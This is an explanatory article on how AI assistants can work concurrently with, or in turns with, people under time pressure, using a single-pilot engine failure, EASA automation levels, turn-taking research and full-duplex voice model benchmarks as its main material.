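# Concurrent and turn-taking interaction between people and AI assistants in time-critical tasks

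## Pilots, assistants and time pressure

An AI assistant is software that helps a person with a task by informing, advising or carrying out parts of it, while the person remains responsible. The two can take turns, with one waiting while the other contributes, or work concurrently, with both contributing over the same period. The choice is mostly a matter of convenience when someone drafts a letter with a chatbot, because a delay doesn't affect the letter. It matters more in flight, because a climbing airliner covers seven or eight kilometres a minute while its pilots read, listen or think.

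Few experiments have directly compared concurrent and turn-taking interaction. Most of what researchers know about sharing urgent work comes from studies of human crews and older automation, such as autopilots. How far those findings apply to AI assistants is debatable. Much of the evidence and vocabulary comes from research on cockpits.

### Who does what in a cockpit

An airliner has two pilots, and at any moment one is the pilot flying and the other is the pilot monitoring. The pilot flying controls the flight path, either by hand or by setting the autopilot. The pilot monitoring watches the instruments and the other pilot, talks to air traffic control, reads the checklists and operates systems such as the landing gear. The captain and first officer commonly swap roles from one flight to the next, and the captain stays in command in either role.

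Two pilots already work concurrently. The pilot monitoring can call out a falling speed while the pilot flying is still turning, but this protects the flight only if the pilot monitoring notices the problem and speaks up. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, an opinion article in *Communications of the ACM* about what AI designers can learn from aviation, gives reasons to doubt that people will reliably do either. In a classic study of people watching for rare events, even highly motivated subjects struggled to stay attentive for more than about half an hour. In the Tenerife disaster of 1977, the deadliest accident in aviation history, one cited factor was the reluctance of junior crew to challenge their captain. Neither case involved an AI assistant, but designers now hope to give assistants the jobs of watching for problems and speaking up about them.

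### Autopilots, warnings and assistants

An autopilot holds targets the pilot has set, such as a heading, altitude or speed, but does not check whether those targets still make sense. A warning system compares measurements with limits and sounds an alarm when a value crosses one. An AI assistant takes more of the situation into account, can propose or carry out a course of action, and can exchange information with the pilot about it.

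The border between warning systems and assistants is blurred, since collision-avoidance equipment on airliners already instructs pilots to climb or descend. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (Kirwan, 2025), a study from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, distinguishes intelligent assistants from conventional automation by their autonomy. An intelligent assistant can form goals and decisions and execute them together with people, whereas conventional automation does exactly what its programmers specified. Kirwan expects that training alone will not let pilots follow how a learned model reached its answer, so they will need an added layer of explanation, and will reject the advice if they do not come to trust it. Kirwan also expects the pilot's role to change. Today a pilot stands ready to take over if, say, an automatic landing fails, but collaboration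 would make pilot and machine depend on each other. These are arguments about design, made before anyone has long experience with such systems.

Software companies like to call their assistants "co-pilots". *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* defends the metaphor on the ground that the pilot, not the co-pilot, assigns and withdraws tasks and is responsible for the result. This doesn't quite fit airline crews, because a human first officer is a trained pilot who regularly serves as pilot flying. An assistant that can handle the radio but cannot land the aircraft has a much narrower role than a first officer.

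### An engine fails in the climb

Suppose a twin-engined aircraft is climbing through cloud a few minutes after take-off, with one pilot and an AI assistant aboard. The assistant has access to the instruments, the radio and a database of airports. When one engine fails, the pilot has four jobs to do.

When one of two engines fails, the pilot's first priority is to keep control of the aircraft. The working engine pushes on one side only, so the nose swings towards the dead engine and the pilot has to hold it straight with the rudder. With half the thrust gone, the aircraft cannot climb as steeply, and the pilot must lower the nose to keep the speed up. Below a certain speed, the rudder can no longer counter the uneven thrust, and the aircraft yaws and rolls out of control.

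Securing the engine means shutting it down so that it cannot feed a fire or add drag. The crew reduces power, cuts off the fuel and, on a propeller aircraft, turns the blades edge-on to the air. Rushing these steps is dangerous. In 2015 the crew of TransAsia Airways Flight 235 lost power in one engine shortly after take-off from Taipei, shut down the working one, and crashed.

Talking to air traffic control clears other aircraft out of the way and alerts the rescue services, but it occupies the pilot's voice and hearing while the other jobs continue. Choosing an airport takes the most thought. The nearest one may have a short runway or low cloud, and the choice also depends on how the shutdown went.

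In a crew of two, the pilot flying would control the aircraft while the pilot monitoring worked through the shutdown and made the radio calls. The pilot flying would also confirm the correct engine before any irreversible step. A lone pilot has no one to share this work with, but an assistant could take on part of the pilot monitoring's role. How much that helps depends largely on whether the assistant does its part while the pilot is busy or only when the pilot stops to attend to it.

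### Time required and time available

In a time-critical task the situation keeps changing while people decide, so a correct action taken too late fails. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, can express the pressure as a ratio:

time pressure = time required ÷ time available

Time available runs from the first detectable sign of trouble to the last moment at which the right action still works. Time required is how long the person needs to notice, understand, decide and act. When the ratio of time required to time available is well below one, the person has time to spare. As the ratio approaches one, any delay matters. Above one, the person must drop a task, do it less well or get help.

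Suppose that high ground ahead gives the pilot 60 seconds to begin a turn, and that noticing, deciding and acting take 35. The ratio of time needed to time available is about 0.6. Startle, the brief disruption of thinking that follows a sudden shock, adds roughly 20 seconds by Kirwan's estimate, bringing the total to 55 seconds and the ratio to 0.92. If the pilot then waits ten seconds for the assistant to finish a spoken message, the total is 65 seconds and the turn comes too late, however good the message was. (Only the startle figure comes from the literature; the other numbers are illustrative.) If the pilot had kept working during the message, it might have added less than ten seconds. It might also have slowed the work it overlapped with, which this calculation can't determine.

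The four jobs have different deadlines. A pilot can lose control of the aircraft in seconds, while the choice of airport can often wait some minutes. The pilot has to judge these deadlines as well as meet them, and can shut down the wrong engine by rushing a job that could have waited.

### Workload, situation awareness and error

Workload is the demand a task places on a person relative to what that person can give at that moment. A radio call that is trivial in cruise can be too much while the pilot is pressing a rudder pedal to keep the nose straight. An assistant that takes over a task also adds the work of listening to it and checking it, so designers should measure whether total workload falls, using questionnaires, secondary tasks or physiological signals.

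Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. A pilot may see that the speed is dropping without realizing that the engine has failed, or may realize that and still not foresee that the aircraft cannot clear the hills. Automation can reduce situation awareness because people attend to other things while a machine does the work. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* cites China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747 that lost an engine in 1985. Reliance on the autopilot during the failure contributed to the pilot's disorientation, and the aircraft fell 30,000 feet out of control. This is a single accident, and it involved a 1980s autopilot that could not explain its actions. A modern assistant might be able to, but it might also give a tired crew another reason to stop monitoring the flight.

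An error is a wrong action, a right action done badly, or a needed action taken too late or not at all. Most errors in flight do no harm because somebody catches them, so an error is not the same as a bad outcome. Overreliance is a recurring error with machines that advise. It means following an assistant when the person's own judgement or other available information would have been better, and it includes inaction. Analyses of accidents from the early years of autopilots found pilots who blindly accepted the autopilot's output, and others who did nothing because it had not alerted them.

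### Settings that resemble a cockpit

People who drive cars, answer emergency calls, run industrial control rooms or work in operating theatres face versions of the same problem. The traffic, the caller's condition, the chemical reaction or the patient's blood pressure changes whether or not anyone is ready. People must use the same eyes, ears, hands and voice for several tasks at once. Some mistakes cannot be corrected, and a person remains accountable throughout.

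Researchers have long applied findings from one of these settings to another. Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, a founding text on overreliance, covered both industrial plants and flight decks. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* cites studies in which drivers became complacent and responded more slowly to hazards when using adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead.

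Differences between settings limit how far findings from cockpits apply elsewhere. Pilots rehearse emergencies such as engine failures in simulators, but drivers get almost no such practice. Emergency call-takers work mainly through speech, so a talking assistant competes with the caller for their attention. A control-room operator may have many minutes to respond and a wall of displays to consult. Cockpit findings are most likely to hold in settings where the same senses are busy and people have a similar amount of time to respond.

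### Cockpit assistants in 2026

Most existing AI tools for pilots are prototypes or narrow aids. In *AI Comes to the Cockpit*, Siff (2026) found more than a dozen companies working on AI products for aircraft, some already on sale for general aviation (private and light aircraft). Merlin Pilot is meant to act as a virtual safety pilot and later fly autonomously, while Daedalean's PilotEye uses cameras to spot hazards and avoid collisions. In September 2026, *Dassault Tests Rafale with New AI Technologies for Crew Support* (Satam, 2026) reported that the French Rafale fighter had flown with two AI technologies that could go into later versions of the aircraft. Airbus signed an agreement with the French AI company Mistral in May. The first applications are documentation and pilot assistance, according to the headline of Aviation Week's *Airbus' Link With Mistral AI Targets Documentation, Pilot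 Assistance*.

Research prototypes come closer to the engine-failure case. Kirwan describes three from HAIKU, an EU research project. One directs a startled single pilot to the instruments that matter. Another negotiates with a flight crew over where to divert when weather closes an airport, weighing runway length, fuel, distance and passengers' connections. The third handles repetitive tasks for a controller running a remote airport tower, and can take certain actions unless the controller vetoes them. Licensed pilots and controllers have worked with the prototypes in simulations, but the designs are at an early stage. Another EU project, SafeTeam, defined an assistant for alarms about unstabilised approaches, in which an aircraft nears the runway too fast, too high or badly aligned. CORDIS, the EU's research database, also lists a SafeTeam assistant for air traffic control. The European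 projects DARWIN and JARVIS have also run trials. MIT researchers built Air-Guardian, which tracks a pilot's eyes and, according to MIT News' *Virtual Co-Pilots And Beyond*, assists when the pilot's attention wavers.

Announcements like these show that people are building assistants, but they are poor evidence that the assistants help. None compares a concurrent version with a turn-taking one.

The EU's AI Act regulates AI by use and risk, and does not ban large language models (the technology behind chatbots) as such. Kirwan, however, takes it to exclude them from safety-critical systems because they can invent facts. The practical obstacle to using one in a cockpit assistant is proving to a regulator that it is reliable enough.

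### What the European regulator is preparing

That regulator, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), is making rules in response to the AI Act, which came into force in August 2024 and sets requirements for high-risk systems. In its brief for the work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, EASA plans to create a general framework first and then change the rules for each branch of aviation, including air operations and aircrew licensing.

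On 10 November 2025, EASA published its first formal proposal, which covers AI that assists people or works cooperatively with them. Public comments closed in March 2026, but as of September EASA had not published its responses, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). The agency plans a second proposal that applies the framework to individual domains. In June, EASA (2026) also released a draft third issue of its technical concept paper, which adds advanced automation, where the responsible person may be remote or absent. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in Kuala Lumpur, EASA (2026) warned that operators may trust a system too much or too little, and that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

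EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (March 2024), the second issue of the concept paper, contains the classification that the rule-making builds on. It sorts systems by authority, the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval. The last column of the table below applies each level to the engine failure.

| Level | What the system does | Authority of the person | With a failed engine, for example |
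|---|---|---|---|
| 1A, augmentation | Supports gathering and analysing information | Full | Highlights which engine has lost thrust |
| 1B, assistance | Supports decisions | Full | Ranks the airports within reach |
| 2A, cooperation | Decides under direction and acts automatically | Full | Configures the aircraft for the approach the pilot has chosen |
| 2B, collaboration | Decides and acts under supervision | Partial | Takes over the radio and renegotiates who does what |
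| 3A, safeguarded automation | Decides and acts; a person can override for safety | Limited, upon alerting | Flies the diversion while someone on the ground stands by |
| 3B, non-supervised automation | Decides and acts alone | None | Flies the diversion with nobody involved |

The step from 2A (cooperation) to 2B (collaboration) matters most for teamwork. In cooperation, the system helps the person reach their own goal, following a division of tasks that its designers fixed beforehand. Communication is secondary, and the two need not share an understanding of the situation. In collaboration, they pursue a joint goal, share situation awareness and redistribute tasks in real time. (EASA adds that a machine has only a "situation representation" and that it uses "situation awareness" for ease of reading.) EASA's example of 2B is a virtual co-pilot that can converse in natural language, in an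 aircraft with a reduced crew.

EASA also allows a person and a system to work on different tasks at the same time, but never on the same task. In its example of a descent, the system manages speed through the throttle and airbrakes while the pilot manages attitude and trim and does not touch the throttles.

Aircraft equipment is graded by how much harm its failure could do, with A the strictest grade. Under the 2024 guidance, EASA will initially accept no machine-learning component that needs grade A or B, but it intends to revisit this limit as experience grows.

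The levels define who decides but leave timing mostly open. A 1B adviser could suggest an airport while the pilot is still struggling to control the yaw, or wait until the pilot asks. Only 2B, which includes reallocating tasks in real time, comes close to requiring the pilot and the assistant to work at the same time.

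## What it means to work concurrently rather than in turns

For sorting assistants by timing, interaction counts as concurrent only if both parties contribute over the same period and each can respond to the other before either has finished. In turn-taking interaction, one party waits for the other to finish before responding, and then the roles swap. A contribution is anything that advances the task, such as a spoken warning, a calculation or the movement of a lever.

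People can work at the same time without being able to respond to each other. Two surveyors who measure opposite ends of a field all day and compare notes in the evening, for example, learn of each other's findings too late to measure differently. *Designing Creative AI Partners with COFI* (2022), a framework for systems in which people and AI create things together, calls an interaction concurrent when both partners participate continuously and in parallel, as when they draw on one picture at once instead of alternating. That is enough for drawing, but a pilot needs an assistant that can also change what it is doing halfway through a task if the second engine starts to lose oil pressure or the pilot drops the original plan.

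### Four levels of overlap

Two parties can overlap in what they perceive, what they work out, what they communicate and what they do.

| Level | What both parties do at the same time | With a failed engine, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving | Take in the situation and each other's contributions | The assistant hears the pilot and reads the instruments while it is speaking |
| Working | Think, calculate or plan | The assistant compares airports while the pilot works out what has failed |
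| Communicating | Send messages | The pilot says "left engine" over the assistant's half-finished sentence |
| Acting | Change something in the world | The assistant retunes the radio while the pilot holds the rudder |

A system can be concurrent at one level and turn-taking at another. According to *Interaction Models*, the AI company Thinking Machines' May 2026 announcement of a model for live collaboration, most commercial general-purpose models perceive nothing of what the user is doing until the user finishes typing or speaking. They also take in nothing new while generating an answer, unless the user interrupts. The company has a rival design to promote, but its description fits an ordinary chatbot well. The user can read, think and act as the answer appears, so only the user perceives continuously.

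Perceiving is the most important of the four, because nobody can respond to a message they haven't perceived. But an assistant that watches and listens all the time may still wait for the pilot to stop talking before it speaks.

People and AI agents who work at the same time can still depend on each other. *EMIP* (2026) presents a virtual world in which they talk and build things together. In one of its examples, the AI agent explains how much material a bridge needs while the person collects logs and cuts planks. In another, the AI agent can continue its work only while the person stays near a lever. The two depend on each other most when both act on the same quantity, such as the angle of a rudder. Engineers call this shared control.

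### How people take turns in conversation

Much of what researchers know about turn-taking comes from ordinary talk between people, most of it neither urgent nor technical. Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson (1974) observed from tape recordings, in *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation*, that people overwhelmingly speak one at a time and that overlaps are common but brief.

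They explained this with rules that apply wherever a speaker's word, phrase or sentence could be complete. If the speaker has chosen who goes next, for example by asking someone a question, that person must take over. Otherwise anyone may start, and whoever starts first gets the turn. If nobody starts, the speaker may carry on, and the same rules apply at the next possible ending. Speakers change smoothly under these rules only if listeners can predict where an ending will fall.

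Levinson and Torreira (2015), in *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language*, measured speech and silence in 348 English telephone conversations, about 38 hours of talk. One person was speaking 77% of the time, nobody was speaking 19.2% of the time, and both were speaking 3.8% of the time. Speakers overlapped at 30% of speaker changes, but the overlap most often lasted about a tenth of a second. In a sample of 200 overlaps, 73% involved a brief acknowledgement or agreement such as "yeah", which listeners usually say without trying to take a turn.

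The gap between speakers in conversation is typically about 200 milliseconds, yet people need around 600 milliseconds or more to turn an idea into speech. Levinson and Torreira conclude that listeners must begin preparing a reply while the other person is still talking. They cite a study of brain activity in which signs of preparation appeared about 1.2 seconds before the end of a predictable turn. People in conversation therefore mostly take turns communicating, but they perceive and work concurrently, which keeps the gaps between turns short.

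The gap between speakers is typically about 200 milliseconds, but it varies. Stivers and colleagues (2009), in *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation*, timed responses in ten languages and found that speakers of all ten avoided overlap and kept silences short. Each language's average gap was within 250 milliseconds of the overall mean. The study timed only answers to yes-or-no questions, but Language Log's *Speaker-change offsets* found a broadly similar pattern across all changes of speaker in a much larger set of English telephone calls. Some communities are slower to respond. *Expanded transition spaces* cites an average of 0.75 seconds between question and answer in Garrwa, an Australian Aboriginal language, though from only 62 exchanges.

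The medium also affects how much effort turn-taking requires. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, distinguish cotemporality, where one person receives a message roughly as the other produces it, from simultaneity, where both can send and receive at once. A telephone call has both. A chat program that sends a line only when the typist presses return is cotemporal but not simultaneous. In engineering terms, a telephone is full duplex, while a walkie-talkie is half duplex because it can't send and receive at once.

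Pilots can talk over each other inside the cockpit, but on the radio two transmissions at once can block each other. This happened in the Tenerife disaster, when the crew that was taking off heard a squeal instead of two messages that might have stopped them. Clark and Brennan note that pilots say "over" to mark the end of a turn when only one party can be heard at a time. They add that people try to fit more into each turn when it is hard to change speakers. If the same is true with assistants, one that is slow to let the user speak will encourage long messages, which are poorly suited to emergencies.

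### Lookalikes and hard cases

A turn-taking system can reply quickly enough to seem concurrent. In the Thinking Machines tests, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live answered within 0.57 seconds in its faster setting, against 0.40 seconds for Thinking Machines' own model. A pilot would hardly notice that difference, but the lack of concurrency would become obvious if the pilot asked for a call-out each time the speed dropped by ten knots. Thinking Machines gives the example of someone asking a voice system to count push-ups. The system promptly agrees and then stays silent because it is waiting for the person to speak again.

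Initiative, the ability to contribute without being asked, is also separate from concurrency. *Evaluating Creativity in Computational Co-Creative Systems* (2018) calls a system mixed-initiative when the computer contributes proactively as well as on request. It notes that many systems for joint creative work have an explicit turn-taking process, but don't need one. An assistant that waits for a pause and then volunteers the name of an airport has initiative but still takes turns. A live interpreter may have no initiative, starting only on request and translating only what someone else says, yet it speaks at the same time as that person.

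How autonomous a system is doesn't determine whether it works concurrently with a person. An aircraft at EASA's highest level of automation, flying a diversion alone, doesn't interact with anyone. A display that makes no decisions still works concurrently with the pilot if it reorders the reachable airports as the pilot turns the aircraft and drops any the pilot rejects.

Unattended background work is harder to classify, because the same software can be turn-taking or concurrent depending on what its user can see and change. If a chatbot spends ten minutes on a question while its user makes lunch, both are busy at the same time, but neither can respond to the other until the answer arrives. This is turn-taking with a long turn. The two are working concurrently if the user can read partial results and redirect the work, and the chatbot takes the new instruction into account before it finishes.

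A challenge-and-response checklist shows the opposite mixture, a turn-taking procedure within a concurrent partnership. The pilot monitoring reads an item aloud, then waits for the pilot flying to check it and answer before reading the next. These strict turns make it harder to skip an item. Meanwhile, the pilot flying keeps control of the aircraft and both pilots can see the instruments. The labels "concurrent" and "turn-taking" therefore apply to a particular task over a particular stretch of time, not to the crew as a whole.

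Aircraft collision-avoidance equipment has existed for decades and meets the definition in a narrow way. It tracks nearby aircraft continuously and calls for a climb whatever the pilot is doing or saying. If the aircraft then climbs too slowly, it may call for a faster climb. The pilot and the equipment act at the same time and respond to each other, but the equipment responds to the pilot only through the aircraft's movements. A pilot can't tell it that the other aircraft is already in sight. Concurrency evidently doesn't require much intelligence, and making an assistant more intelligent doesn't necessarily make it more concurrent.

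### The engine failure as two timelines

The time each mode takes depends on how long the steps last and which steps must wait for others. The table splits the response to the engine failure into six steps. All the numbers in the table and the calculation that follows are invented.

| Step | Who does it | Seconds | What must come first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady the aircraft | Pilot | 20 | Nothing |
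| Identify the failed engine | Assistant | 5 | Nothing |
| Confirm the engine and shut it down | Pilot | 25 | A steady aircraft and an identified engine |
| Declare the emergency by radio | Assistant | 15 | An identified engine |
| Rank the airports within reach | Assistant | 30 | Nothing |
| Choose an airport | Pilot | 10 | The shutdown and the ranking |

If pilot and assistant take turns, the total is simple addition:

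time in turns = all contributions + all gaps

The contributions take 105 seconds in total. In the order of the table, there are four handovers, and the two-second gap at each one adds 8 seconds in all, so the pilot has chosen an airport after 113 seconds.

If they work concurrently, and the assistant can rank airports while it talks on the radio, a different sum applies:

concurrent time ≥ longest chain of dependent steps + coordination

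The pilot has the longest chain of tasks. Steadying the aircraft (20 seconds), shutting down the engine (25) and choosing an airport (10) take 55 seconds in total. Coordination is the extra time the pilot and assistant spend keeping each other informed. If the assistant gives three updates, and the pilot needs four seconds to hear each one and return to the task, coordination adds 12 seconds, for a total of 67. This is a minimum, because the pilot may also work more slowly with the assistant's radio call in the headset.

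Most of the 46 seconds saved come from the choice of airport, which is the least urgent job. When the work is done in turns, the engine is off after 54 seconds. When it is done concurrently, the engine would be off after 45 seconds, or after 53 if two of the three updates come before the shutdown is complete. In that second case, the pilot gains only one second on the shutdown.

Working concurrently saves even less time when one step depends on another. Suppose the damage affects how far the aircraft can fly, so the assistant can't rank the airports until the shutdown is over. The longest chain now takes 85 seconds, and the same three updates bring the total to 97, only 16 seconds less than taking turns. If the updates are so unclear that the pilot needs ten seconds to sort out each one, the total rises to 115 seconds, two seconds more than taking turns.

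Coordination takes time, and an assistant can't avoid that by saying nothing. Clark and Brennan argue that speakers ordinarily look for positive evidence that their partner has understood them, and that they use special techniques when exact wording matters. In a study they cite, customers calling British directory enquiries repeated the telephone number back to the operator more than 70% of the time. A pilot should likewise repeat "left engine" before cutting off the fuel, even though it takes a second or two.

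### Designers and an AI agent on one canvas

Evidence about people working concurrently with an AI system is scarce, and some of the most detailed comes from web design. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together*, watched professional designers work concurrently with an AI agent on a shared canvas in Figma, a design program. They did not compare this with a turn-taking version.

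Ten designers gave the initial system spoken instructions, and its agent then drew on the canvas one step at a time. Seeing the steps helped them judge early where the agent was heading, and some used the time to gather material for the next part of the page. Most also wanted to join in, but the agent did not distinguish the designer's changes to the canvas from its own, so it sometimes misread or reverted edits that a designer made while it was working. Designers who ran into this avoided intervening again. The designer and the agent could act at the same time, but the agent could not respond sensibly to a change without knowing who had made it.

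The researchers then built CLEO, which tracks the designer's actions separately from its own. It revises its plan when the designer's edits conflict with the plan or suggest a new direction. Twelve designers used it for a 30-minute task and a 40-minute task. The next day they watched recordings of themselves and explained what they had been doing.

In the study, a turn is everything the agent does in response to one request, up to ten cycles of reasoning, acting and checking, so a designer can work alongside the agent during a turn. Designers did so at least once in 86 of the sessions' 255 turns (33.73%). Some edited the element the agent was working on or completed a subtask still on its list. Others made a change by hand to show the agent what they wanted, or copied its unfinished work for their own use.

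That percentage doesn't quite measure concurrent interaction as defined here. Son and colleagues classify spoken instructions to a working agent separately, in a category that appeared in 26.67% of turns, although guiding an agent before it has finished is a clear case of mutual response. The percentage does include cases where a designer duplicates unfinished work and edits the copy elsewhere, which may require no response from the agent. In 29.8% of turns the designers only left the agent to work, and in another 14.12% they only watched. So at most about 56% of turns included any intervention.

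The designers' reasons for joining in suggest limits on how far the findings apply to a cockpit. They tended to work on the canvas with the agent when they had nothing else to do, and to leave the agent alone when their own work needed full concentration. A pilot whose engine has failed needs full concentration from the start. Several of the triggers for joining in were also specific to creative work, such as getting a new idea from a half-finished layout. The sessions had time limits, but the canvas stayed as it was while a designer thought, so a ten-second delay did not make an edit fail. The researchers also did not vary the agent's speed, which would matter a great deal under time pressure.

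The confusion over who had changed what is more likely to carry over to the cockpit. EASA's rule that a pilot and a system may not work on the same task at once would prevent some of this confusion, but one party's task often affects the other's. If the fuel flow to an engine drops to zero, an assistant has to determine whether the pilot cut it off or the supply failed. A designer loses an edit when an agent in Figma gets this kind of judgment wrong, but an assistant in an aircraft could restore fuel to an engine that the pilot has just shut down because it is on fire.

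## How an AI system listens, speaks and works at once

An assistant can respond to a pilot in mid-sentence only if it keeps listening while it speaks. Small research models, such as Kyutai's Moshi, have done this since 2024, and in 2026 developers began to combine this ability with slower models that reason in the background. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from tests of the AI systems themselves, on recorded speech or in simple video games, and little of it concerns people under time pressure.

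### Waiting for silence

The first voice version of ChatGPT chained three models. One transcribed the user's speech, another wrote a reply and the last read it aloud. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live* (2026), the announcement of the company's current voice models, says that the replies were slow and that information could get lost between models. The next version, Advanced Voice Mode, handled speech within a single model and was faster, but it still worked in turns.

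Most turn-based systems use a separate voice-activity detector to decide when the user has finished speaking. Once a silence has lasted long enough, the main model receives the whole turn and starts to answer. The model takes in nothing new while it answers, but the detector can cut the answer short if it picks up the user's voice.

The designer has to choose how long a silence must last to mark the end of a turn. Suppose the pilot with the failed engine says "shut down the left", pauses for a second to correct the rudder, and adds "no, the right". A detector that waits half a second passes on an instruction to shut down the wrong engine. A detector that waits a second and a half catches the correction but delays every reply by that long. People avoid this choice by predicting the end of a turn, which a system that waits for silence can't do. Advanced Voice Mode could also mistake noise for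 the end of a turn.

### Slices of a fifth of a second

Thinking Machines' model, TML-Interaction-Small, divides time into 200-millisecond slices, which the company calls micro-turns, and has no separate turn detector. In each slice, the model processes 200 milliseconds of sound, video and text and generates 200 milliseconds of output, which may be silence. Input and output go into a single sequence, one slice after another, so whenever the model generates a new slice, it has a record of what it has just taken in and said, including any stretch where both parties were talking.

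The model still alternates between input and output, but it does so several times a second, so it seems to the pilot to listen and speak at once. If the pilot says "no, the right" while the model is talking, those words can affect what it says a fraction of a second later. The model can still misjudge a pause and start talking too early, even if it can correct itself sooner. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, an article about OpenAI's similar system, therefore goes too far when it argues that full duplex removes the need to guess whether a speaker has finished. A quick correction is enough for a spoken reply, but it may not be if the assistant has already cut off the fuel.

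Such short slices limit the model's size, because it has to keep up with the conversation. TML-Interaction-Small has 276 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, but uses only 12 billion of them at a time. Thinking Machines' larger models were too slow for this in May. To save time, the server keeps the sequence in memory and adds each slice to the end. But a two-hour flight would add 36,000 slices to it. The company lists very long sessions and poor connections among its unsolved problems, and both are likely in an aircraft.

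When a task needs longer thought or a web search, the fast model passes it and the whole conversation to a background model. Meanwhile, the fast model keeps talking and listening, and it brings in the results when they suit what the user is doing. On BigBench Audio, which tests reasoning about spoken questions, the fast model scored 75.7% alone. With the background model it scored 96.5%, about the same as the best rival.

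### What the benchmarks measure

Thinking Machines tested its model on Full-Duplex-Bench, which it calls FD-bench, although FD-Bench is the name of a different benchmark. Version 1 covers pauses, interruptions, changes of speaker and acknowledgements such as "uh-huh". The model replied in 0.40 seconds on this version, the fastest time in the company's comparison, while the slowest system took 2.14 seconds. Version 1.5 concentrates on overlapping speech. Thinking Machines' model averaged 77.8 on it, and the others scored between 39.0 and 54.3.

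In *Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5* (Lin, Kuan and colleagues, 2025), a computer plays synthetic speech to a model that is already talking. If the user interrupts with a new request, the model should stop and respond to it. It should keep talking if the user only says "uh-huh" or speaks to someone else, or if a stranger is talking in the background. A language model classifies the response from a transcript, and software measures how quickly the tested model stopped and how quickly it spoke again.

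The five systems that Lin and colleagues tested in 2025 tended to fail in one of two ways. OpenAI's GPT-4o Realtime stopped talking an average of 0.23 seconds after an interruption began and handled the new request 78% of the time, but it also replied to 91% of remarks meant for someone else and 93% of background speech. Amazon's Nova Sonic correctly talked through 98% of background speech, but also through 71% of real interruptions. In a cockpit, the first kind of system would answer the pilot's radio calls and the controller's instructions to other aircraft, and the second would talk over the pilot. Thinking Machines says its model did well in all four scenarios, but it published only the average, so outsiders can't tell which fault remains.

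Stopping promptly is also easier than adjusting an answer midway, which concurrent interaction often requires. In *DuplexAct*, Dong, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested 14 voice models, though not TML-Interaction-Small or OpenAI's GPT-Live. The four commercial models stopped every time the user interrupted, typically after about two seconds. In other cases, the models needed to keep talking but shorten or simplify the answer. They usually kept talking, but when they did, they shortened the answer an average of only 4.5% of the time and simplified it only 5.7% of the time. A pilot who says "yes, I know that runway" during a list of airports would probably have to hear the rest of the description or stop the assistant and ask again.

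High scores don't guarantee good conversation either. *From Metrics to Natural Dialogue* (Soltani and Boulianne, 2026) applied the same kind of measures to conversations between people and found a trade-off between optimising the scores and keeping the conversation natural.

### GPT-Live and its safety checks

In July 2026, OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's turn-based voice mode with GPT-Live, which also pairs a full-duplex voice model with a slower one. The voice model decides many times a second whether to speak, listen, pause, interrupt or use a tool. At launch, it passed harder questions to GPT-5.5 and could keep talking while GPT-5.5 worked on them. In September, OpenAI opened the voice model to outside developers, who can pair it with a background model of their choice (*Build more natural voice experiences with GPT-Live-1 in the API*, 2026). OpenAI reports that the voice model scored 30 percentage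 points higher on Full-Duplex-Bench than GPT-Realtime-2.1, one of the models Dong and colleagues tested.

OpenAI also compared GPT-Live-1 with its turn-based predecessor in matched conversations of five to ten minutes. Human raters preferred GPT-Live-1 75.7% of the time, according to *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*. Speak, a language-learning company, found that the new model interrupted learners almost 80% less often than earlier turn-based systems. These comparisons involve casual talk and language lessons, where a slow reply does little harm. GPT-Live also gives better answers than its predecessor, so its timing may not fully explain the raters' preference.

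Continuous speech makes safety checks harder because the user may hear the start of a sentence before the system has checked the end. OpenAI's safety report, the *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), describes checks that run on both sides of the conversation as it happens. If they detect potentially unsafe content, the system can steer or interrupt the reply, play a spoken warning, show sources of help on the screen or, in higher-risk cases, end the call. When GPT-Live delegates work to another model, that model's safeguards also apply.

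The tests in the system card focus on what the model says in areas such as self-harm, sexual content and emotional reliance on AI. They don't cover answers that were correct a minute earlier but are now out of date. The remedies also suit a consumer product better than a cockpit, because a pilot would lose the assistant if a false alarm ended the call during an engine failure.

Newer models work in even shorter slices. *D2* (2026), published in October, converts turn-based speech models to full duplex. Its version of Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni uses 80-millisecond slices and takes 0.521 seconds to start a reply. That is slower than the 0.40 seconds Thinking Machines reported with longer slices, so slice length alone does not determine the delay. *AmphionLive* (Wu, 2026) describes a free system, released in December, that also makes a decision every 80 milliseconds. Its users can hear how a background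 task is going and interrupt or redirect it before it finishes.

### Fast and slow agents in a video game

Researchers had already tried dividing an agent into fast and slow parts in Overcooked, a video game in which players share a kitchen and prepare orders under time pressure. An agent from 2023 used a small language model for speed alongside a large one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) objected in *Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework* that small models were still a poor compromise and that the agent needed instructions from its human partner.

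Zhang and colleagues first tested language models that controlled a cook directly. Models with fewer than 20 billion parameters responded quickly but often achieved almost nothing, while reasoning models took so long that they missed orders. All of them did worse than a finite-state machine, a simple program that moves between fixed states according to rules. The researchers therefore built DPT-Agent, which uses such a program to control the cook's moment-to-moment actions, so the cook keeps moving however long the language model takes. The language model runs alongside the program, infers what the human partner is trying to do, and rewrites the program's rules when necessary. DPT-Agent did better than the other language-model agents they tested, both with scripted partners and with people.

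*System Switch* (2026) describes an agent that uses slow reasoning only when its fast model is uncertain or making too little progress. This saves computation, but the world can still change while the slow reasoning runs.

### Answers that arrive out of date

Suppose the assistant asks its background model to rank the airports within reach, and the answer takes 30 seconds. After 12 seconds, a controller reports that the nearest airport has closed its runway. The background model is still working from the earlier information, so it ranks that airport first. The fast model then reads out the ranking in its usual confident voice.

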